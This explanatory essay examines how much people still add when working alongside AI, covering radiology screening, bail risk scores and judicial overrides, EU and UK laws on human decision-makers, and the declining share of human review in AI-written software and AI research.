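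However, the researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients, the season or other conditions at the centres may have differed. Three months is also a short time. The centres used AI for some examinations in the second period, so the patients examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for several such differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. By contrast, in a small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors new to endoscopy and concluded that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own.

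If the Polish result is right, it matters most where the doctor's job is to catch what the machine misses. The doctor would become less useful as a second opinion even if the machine did not improve, and the hybrid would lose its advantage sooner. Deferral also creates a problem for training. MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. If machines clear most normal images, new radiologists will see fewer of them and have less chance to learn what normal looks like.

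### Why radiologists are still employed

Radiologists still improve accuracy on some images, and on others they have information about the patient that the machine lacks. If machines read every image better than radiologists, the first advantage would disappear, and the second would shrink as hospitals connected the machines to patients' records. Radiologists would still have facts that nobody had written down, such as what a surgeon mentions over the telephone, but they could pass those on without reading the image.

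Radiologists do much besides read images. They advise other doctors on which scan to order, and some carry out procedures such as guiding a needle to a tumour using live images. Better image reading would not remove this work, and cheaper scans might create more of it. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that AI can replace radiologists in diagnosing particular cases and still complement them in the job as a whole. This other work would probably last longer than any other reason for employing radiologists. But it would not keep them reading images jointly with AI, just as the loan officer who moves to handling complaints no longer helps to decide on loans.

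Liability could keep radiologists signing reports long after their judgement has stopped improving them, because a patient whose cancer was missed will want someone held responsible. But this depends on law and insurance, which could change. A manufacturer or hospital could accept responsibility for the machine's errors, and if those were rarer than a radiologist's, insuring against them might cost less than employing the radiologist. Courts might also start to blame doctors who overruled a machine that was right. Fear of being sued would then push radiologists to accept the machine's reading, and their review would become a formality.

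Payment rules are just as easy to change. If an insurer pays only for a doctor's reading, hospitals have a reason to keep the doctor, however good the software is. But insurers can pay for software too. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, already has codes that let hospitals bill for computer analysis of lung nodules and of calcium in the heart's arteries, according to the company announcement *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). An insurer that found the software's reading better and cheaper would have little reason to keep paying for a doctor's as well.

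Radiologists are doing so well now in large part because demand is rising. Aidoc cites a Neiman Institute study that found outpatients' waiting time for a reading more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Hospitals with such delays can use AI to get through the backlog without laying anyone off. If AI cut reading work by 44 per cent, as in MASAI, examinations could rise by 79 per cent before radiologists' reading workload returned to its earlier level. At 3 per cent growth a year, that would take about 20 years.

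But demand protects radiologists' reading work only while each extra scan takes some of their time. The forecasts of a shortage lasting until 2055 therefore depend on how many scans will still need a human reader by then. If machines read every image better than radiologists and regulators let them work alone, hospitals could double the number of scans without needing another radiologist to read them.

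## Bail decisions and the laws that require a human decision-maker

Regulators already let a few programs clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, but in criminal courts that use risk scores, a person still makes the final decision, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these scores. Much of that research concerns bail and measures what judges add to the decision. The law would leave the decision with judges whatever the research found.

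### What a judge decides and what a score predicts

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides what happens to the defendant while the case is pending. She can release him on his promise to come back, or demand cash bail, which is money he must deposit with the court before he can leave. In some cases she can keep him in jail without bail. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail too, although no court has found him guilty. The judge mainly has to assess the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a crime while free.

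A risk score estimates the same risks from records. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, considers the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates the risks of missing court and committing a new crime from 1 to 6 each, and adds a flag if the risk of violent crime is high. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these ratings into a recommendation, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*.

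Such scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six of them, including the PSA. Given one defendant who later got into trouble and one who did not, the scores rated the first as riskier 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores are also old-fashioned. The PSA's weights apparently came from a standard regression and were rounded to whole numbers, which makes it closer to the parole tables of Meehl's day than to a modern AI system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The tools in most courtrooms have therefore not been improving the way chess engines and weather models have.

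### A simulation with New York cases

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York bail cases to test how much better a machine-learning model could do than judges. The comparison was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. He may have the same record as someone another judge released, but his judge may have jailed him for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat he made in court.

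The researchers could get around part of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were stricter than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 900 and jails the 100 it rates as riskiest. That leaves 800 people released, as many as the strict judge released, and the records show how all of them behaved. If 96 of them got into trouble, compared with 120 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm chose better. This comparison cannot cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about them.

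In simulations, the algorithm either reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime fell as well. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Much of the gain came from avoiding the judges' inconsistency. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people whose latest offence was minor and treating low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their day-to-day variation.

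No court has tried this, and the simulated gains come from letting the algorithm decide rather than advise a judge. Ashesh Rambachan's later analysis of the same data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, supports a narrower change. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether full automation was also better depended on how one weighed jailing people against preventing misconduct.

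### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Judges in one large mid-Atlantic city see an algorithm's recommendation and often overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether this helps. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be more lenient without being a worse predictor, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 per cent of her defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct had the algorithm chosen the same number to release.

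Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by overruling the algorithm at random. But the remaining 10 per cent, about six people in a sample of only 62, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, a synergy not seen in most experiments.

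The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and years of experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lay in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harder on defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

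Most of these judges were overruling the formula for reasons weaker than the broken leg in Meehl's example. A court could let only the proven judges overrule it, though it would be hard to tell the other judges that they had lost their discretion. It could also train the other judges to look for the right facts. Or it could record those facts and add them to the score, which would remove some of the better judges' advantage. They would keep the rest because they also ordered treatment or counselling more often, while the weaker judges more often asked for money.

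### Two trials of giving judges a score

Simulations and court records cannot fully replace an experiment. From 2017 to 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial of risk scores for judges, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first in a real-world setting. The court official who set bail received the PSA's ratings and recommendation at a random half of first hearings and decided without them at the rest.

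*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Officials who saw the score moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 for new crime, for instance, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when officials saw the score and 58 per cent when they did not. New offences followed in 28 per cent of cases with the score and 27 per cent without it, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

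A second trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table compares it with interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| The PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges ordered release without seeing the PSA | 75% | 18% |
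| Judges ordered release after seeing the PSA | 74% | 24% |
| Judges disagreed with the PSA without seeing it | 30% | 58% |
| Judges disagreed with the PSA after seeing it | 24% | 52% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in both states, but Utah's judges were far harsher than Wisconsin's. Defendants and the local rules behind each recommendation differ between the two states, but probably not by enough to explain a gap between 75 and 18 per cent. The score therefore pulled Utah's judges towards leniency, while in Wisconsin its recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions.

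Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done in Dane County if it had decided alone. Compared with the officials, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the officials when the researchers asked it to decide. Neither system clearly identified more of the people who would have caused trouble than the officials did.

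This finding need not contradict that of Angelova and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA's recommendations as given, so a strict cut-off counted against the PSA even if it ranked people well. About 5 per cent of the defendants went on to commit a violent offence, so a rule that demands cash from 36 per cent must be wrong about at least 31 per cent of all defendants, while an official who demands it from 25 per cent can be wrong about as few as 20 per cent. A more lenient cut-off would have reduced the PSA's disadvantage without improving its predictions. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant, so theirs is the better test of who predicts more accurately. However, Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, because defendants with high ratings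 missed court only a little more often than those with low ones.

### Whether accuracy is the right measure

A judge predicts risk and also decides what to do about it, and a high risk is a good reason for cash bail only if cash bail lowers that risk. Suppose cash bail would reduce one defendant's chance of a new offence from 40 to 38 per cent, and another's from 20 to 8 per cent. A risk score ranks the first defendant higher, but demanding cash bail from 100 people like him would prevent two offences, compared with twelve for 100 people like the second.

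Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that sort defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those whom cash bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would push into crime. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of Dane County's defendants would have caused trouble if released without cash bail, but not if bail was set. If so, better predictions could hardly have changed the results there, whether made by people or algorithms.

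Weighing a needless night in jail against a preventable crime requires a value judgment. Imai and colleagues tried different weights on the Utah data, and their conclusion depended on which they used. The more weight they gave to avoiding cash bail itself, the more the results favoured giving judges the score, because judges who saw it demanded cash less often. With other weights, the data did not show whether the score helped or hurt.

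Fairness raises a similar problem, because its common definitions conflict. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in one group would reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that a score flags three quarters of the future offenders in each group. Half of the people it flags in each group would reoffend, so a flag means the same for everyone. The score must then flag 30 of the 60 harmless people in the first group (50 per cent) but only 15 of the 80 in the second (19 per cent). Nobody can remove this difference without giving up one of the other two equalities, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The same limit applies to a judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe, though nobody usually calculates her rates.

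Some critics, including Julia Dressel, think pretrial decisions should not depend on risk at all. Dressel, who co-wrote a 2018 study comparing a commercial risk score with untrained people, told Yale Scientific, "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial". If she is right, detaining people before trial would be wrong however accurately a judge or an algorithm predicted their risk, and the remedy would be to release them.

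These objections show that somebody has to choose the values, but not that a judge should choose them afresh in each case. A legislature can choose them once, by fixing how sure the state must be before it jails someone. When judges choose, a defendant's liberty depends partly on which judge he gets, and sometimes on when his case is heard. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

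### What the laws require

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that a judicial officer must promptly review an arrest made without a warrant. In Utah, a judge does this and sets bail at the same time, using a file that contains the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. The judge does not see the defendant or hear from a lawyer.

European law has a broader rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does. A company may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand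 that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee press the button. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it supplied only a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave a gap, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having decided anything. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor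 score led to a refusal almost every time.

After this ruling, Article 22 still applies to a decision signed by a loan officer if the outcome actually depends on the score. The court looked at how the decision was made in practice and did not say how much a person must contribute.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those that score borrowers, select job applicants or help judges apply the law. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must usually confirm the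 match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Courts have therefore not yet had the chance to interpret the article.

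Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The Act generally permits them unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a company can't avoid these rules by having an employee merely press a button.

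In September 2026, by contrast, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of such a ban will depend on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

### A right to a human decision

One can also defend such laws by arguing that a person is owed a human decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. When the state jails someone, or a bank turns him away, he may think he has been wronged. He is entitled to put his case to somebody who can understand it and change their mind, and who would have to justify the result to him. A statistical model groups him with people who resemble him on a few recorded facts. Allport's old complaint about this can be restated as a claim about respect, which Meehl's evidence does not address.

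Requiring a human decision-maker can, however, harm both defendants and the public. If the decisions of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study lead to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than an algorithm's would, some of the people they release will harm someone. An algorithm could also have released more people at the same level of misconduct. A defendant jailed because his judge overreacted to another man's crime might well have preferred an algorithm's decision. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concluded in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a right is weak, and that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

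The right to a human decision is also less familiar than it sounds, because defendants in Utah get theirs from someone who has never seen or heard them. Most of the benefits claimed for a human decision come from the hearing, the reasons and the chance to change the outcome. A paper review offers little of that, whether a judge or a program does it.

A right of appeal to a person would preserve much of the benefit of a human decision-maker at lower cost. The machine would decide first, and anyone who objected could explain why to a human who could reverse the decision. British law now provides roughly this, as does Article 22 of the GDPR under its contract and consent exceptions. It is a form of deferral in which the affected person chooses which cases go to a human, and she often has relevant information that the machine lacks. But those who most need an appeal may be the least able to make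 one, and someone already in jail loses days while waiting for it. There is a good case for hearing bail defendants before the decision.

### Why oversight may fail

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. People are poor at judging when an algorithm's advice is wrong, and neither explanations nor instructions to use their discretion reliably fix this. Green argues that the policies do harm because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. He would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit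 its case to public review before it starts.

The bail studies support his main claim, though the judges fail in an unexpected way. They override the scores freely, but mostly in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In Virginia, where judges receive a score at sentencing, its influence fell over time. Article 14 warns overseers about automation bias but not about relying too little on the scores, which seems to be the more common error in American courts.

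One reply to Green is that some people do oversee algorithms well. The six judges in one city who did so are a small group, but they show that it is possible, and courts might learn from them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column, gives the example of airline pilots, who train on the ways automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills. But aviation has had decades to learn from its disasters, and a crash is hard to overlook. A judge who jails a harmless man never finds out that she was wrong, so practice alone may teach her little.

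Another reply to Green is that an official who hears appeals can be worth having even if she predicts no better than the machine. His objection does not apply to that role, but it does rule out citing her presence as proof that the system is safe.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued in a 2019 paper that a person in a complex automated system, such as its overseer, may become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The column in The Straits Times adds that blaming the person who made the final decision can stop an organisation from fixing the system that failed.

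In bail decisions, judges can also shift blame to the algorithm. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that they did so by reducing judges' liability for mistakes. A judge may be named in the newspapers if a man she releases kills someone, but not if she jails a harmless man. If the algorithm recommended leniency, she can say that she followed its recommendation.

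Elish's point and Albright's are compatible. Who gets blamed probably depends on whether the person followed the machine or overruled it, and on who has more power afterwards. A judge can defend her decision by citing the score, but an employer may blame a junior employee for an automated decision because he approved it, even if it was one of 400 he approved that day. Legislators could reduce this unfairness by making the organisation liable for the whole system, including the time and training it gives its reviewers. They would then have less need to hold an individual responsible, and so one less reason to require a person in each decision.

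### Whether law can keep the person's part real

The law can keep a human involved in decisions for decades. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. But Britain reversed its default with a single Act, and the EU postponed Article 14 before it took effect. As machines become cheaper and more accurate, legislators will have more reasons to loosen such rules.

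A law can require a human decision-maker, but it is harder to ensure that the person contributes anything. A court can examine whether the person who signed a decision really made it, as the EU's judges did with SCHUFA, and the obvious evidence is how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine. But that test works badly when the machine is accurate. Suppose that a model is wrong about 2 of every 100 applicants, and that a court regards review as real only if the reviewer reverses at least 5 of the 100 decisions. Even a perfect reviewer must then reverse 3 correct decisions, and a typical one will reverse more, so a bank would have to make mistakes to comply with the law. If the court instead accepts a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the model, it cannot easily tell whether she is still reading the applications.

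A legislator can avoid this by giving the reviewer a task other than making a second prediction. The law could require her to hear the person before deciding, record any new facts and give reasons that the person can challenge. An inspector can check all of this without counting reversals, and can also add files with known errors to see whether she notices them. Even if the machine predicted better than she did, the reviewer would still have real work, because applicants would keep bringing unrecorded facts. If such facts became rare, she would mostly listen and explain. That may be worth paying for, but the machine would in effect make most of the decisions.

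## Software engineering and AI research

Few laws require a person to approve software changes, so software companies can mostly decide how much human checking to keep. Amodei was talking about this field when he spoke of a "centaur phase", and AI companies have since published figures on the share of their own programming and research that machines do. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and each company defines that share differently.

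### How much of the work machines do

Programmers increasingly work with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, or added to its shared version, in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts the merged lines that the company's records attribute to Claude, so it measures only who wrote the code. Engineers still directed the work and reviewed the result.

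Other ways of counting give different numbers. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of code at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that one Anthropic engineer said AI wrote all of his code, while the company gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent company-wide. Shares elsewhere were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's at about 30 per cent in April 2025.

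In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where no human does. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, so even this work is still a hybrid. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

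OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

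This is some of the most direct evidence that people still contribute, but it is hard to interpret. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. The figure covers six months in which the agents were improving, so the latest rate may be lower. It also does not show how much the interventions mattered, since some may have kept the task from failing and others may only have saved the agent a few minutes.

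Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work are smaller when they measure research progress more directly. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

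Staff surveys are a weak basis for such estimates. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the report's survey for its small sample and framing. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### METR's time horizon

METR also produces the best-known outside measure of how much agents can do alone, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic puts the horizon at about four minutes for its best model in March 2024 and 12 hours for its best model two years later, and says it has recently been doubling roughly every four months.

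The measure has become hard to interpret because the models have become too capable for the test. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, could manage "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Two models could both score "at least 16 hours" even if one could do tasks several times as long as the other. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but someone has to write them and measure how long people take to do them.

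A horizon of 16 hours also does not mean that a company can leave the model alone for 16 hours. Suppose a model succeeds at half of its 16-hour tasks. A person needs an hour to check each attempt, always recognises a failure, and has the model try again. She then spends an average of two hours checking for each success, an eighth of the time she would need to do the task herself. If the model succeeded every time, she would still spend an hour checking each task, unless the company trusted the model enough to stop checking.

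### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before anyone merges them.

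The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused all of the increase in developers' output at one company. A study there compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. In code repositories from before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been chance. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

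The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
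| Pull requests that developers went on to merge | 91% | 85% |

If these shares and the growth in volume cover the same months, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month throughout, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of detailed review each person does therefore seems to have stayed roughly constant.

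He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. Developers sometimes revert, or undo, a merged change, usually because it caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code.

One explanation is that human review had not been preventing many of these problems, so the company lost little accuracy by cutting it. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. Either explanation would support the view that human code review is temporary. But reverts mostly reveal faults that are noticed quickly. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that works but is hard to understand causes trouble only when someone has to change it. He and his colleagues therefore take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but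 not as proof that cutting human review did no harm.

Studies of other projects also suggest that human review is declining, though their findings differ on whether AI-written code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for who contributed them. Human comments per thousand lines fell for code both with and without traces of AI. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests that a person and an AI made together received no outside review or comment.

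*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, but developers merged the agents' pull requests faster, perhaps because they were simpler. At the company that He and colleagues studied, though, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

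### How review limits the speed-up

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and test, and a person takes two more to review it. AI then speeds up the writing and testing but not the review.

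| Speed of writing and testing | Hours of writing and testing | Hours of review | Total hours | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 times |
| 2 times as fast | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 4 times as fast | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 10 times as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| 100 times as fast | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 times |
| Instant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 times |

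If people still do a fifth of the original work, a company can produce changes at most five times as fast as before, however fast the machine becomes. The limit is 1 divided by the share of the original work that people still do. It is lower if AI-written code takes longer to review than human-written code.

Cutting review also raises output more as the machine improves. At the start, halving the review time would have reduced the total from 10 hours to 9 and raised output by 11 per cent. Once writing is 100 times as fast, halving the review time reduces the total from 2.08 hours to 1.08 and raises output by 93 per cent. A manager who would never have skimped on review for the smaller gain may well do so for the larger one, even if review prevents as many errors as before.

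Whether a person should review code changes depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a review costs 200 dollars and catches 40 per cent of serious bugs, and each bug that gets through costs 10,000 dollars. Review then pays for itself as long as more than 5 per cent of changes contain such a bug. If a bug in the payment system would cost a million dollars, the threshold there drops to 0.05 per cent. A company that follows this reasoning will stop reviewing its internal tools long before its payment code. Under this arrangement, called deferral, a person may keep reviewing some changes for years after she has stopped seeing most of them.

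Review is only one step between writing code and having a useful product. In work reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Bottlenecks in testing and review could explain this gap, but the extra code may also have been worth less, in which case faster review would not help much.

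Companies can also have another machine do the review, as Anthropic has partly done. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. In a test on past code, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the test does not show how many bugs they had caught that Claude would have missed. Anthropic would need both numbers to decide whether its engineers still add anything.

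### Judgement in research

Much AI research has no automatic test of whether a result is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well agents do such work alone. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model access, and computing time for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

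In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Neither spent half of its $3,000. They also had AI systems review their drafts, and these raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. So they had more trouble deciding which problem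 was fatal and what to do about it than noticing that something was wrong.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that a machine had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes a fault in the set-up less likely. But the study only compares an agent working alone with the standard of a good conference. It does not test how much an agent would have achieved if a researcher had spent an hour a day telling it which ideas to drop.

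Agents do much better when someone has already defined success. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

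Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

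A researcher can use Claude's advice well only if she can tell when she is about to make a bad choice. If four out of five of her choices are good, following Claude every time would improve on her own choice in about 29 per cent of cases. She would gain a great deal by asking only when she was about to go wrong, but if she could recognise those moments, she would hardly need the advice. Deciding when to overrule a formula poses the same difficulty, except that the person must recognise the formula's mistakes rather than her own.

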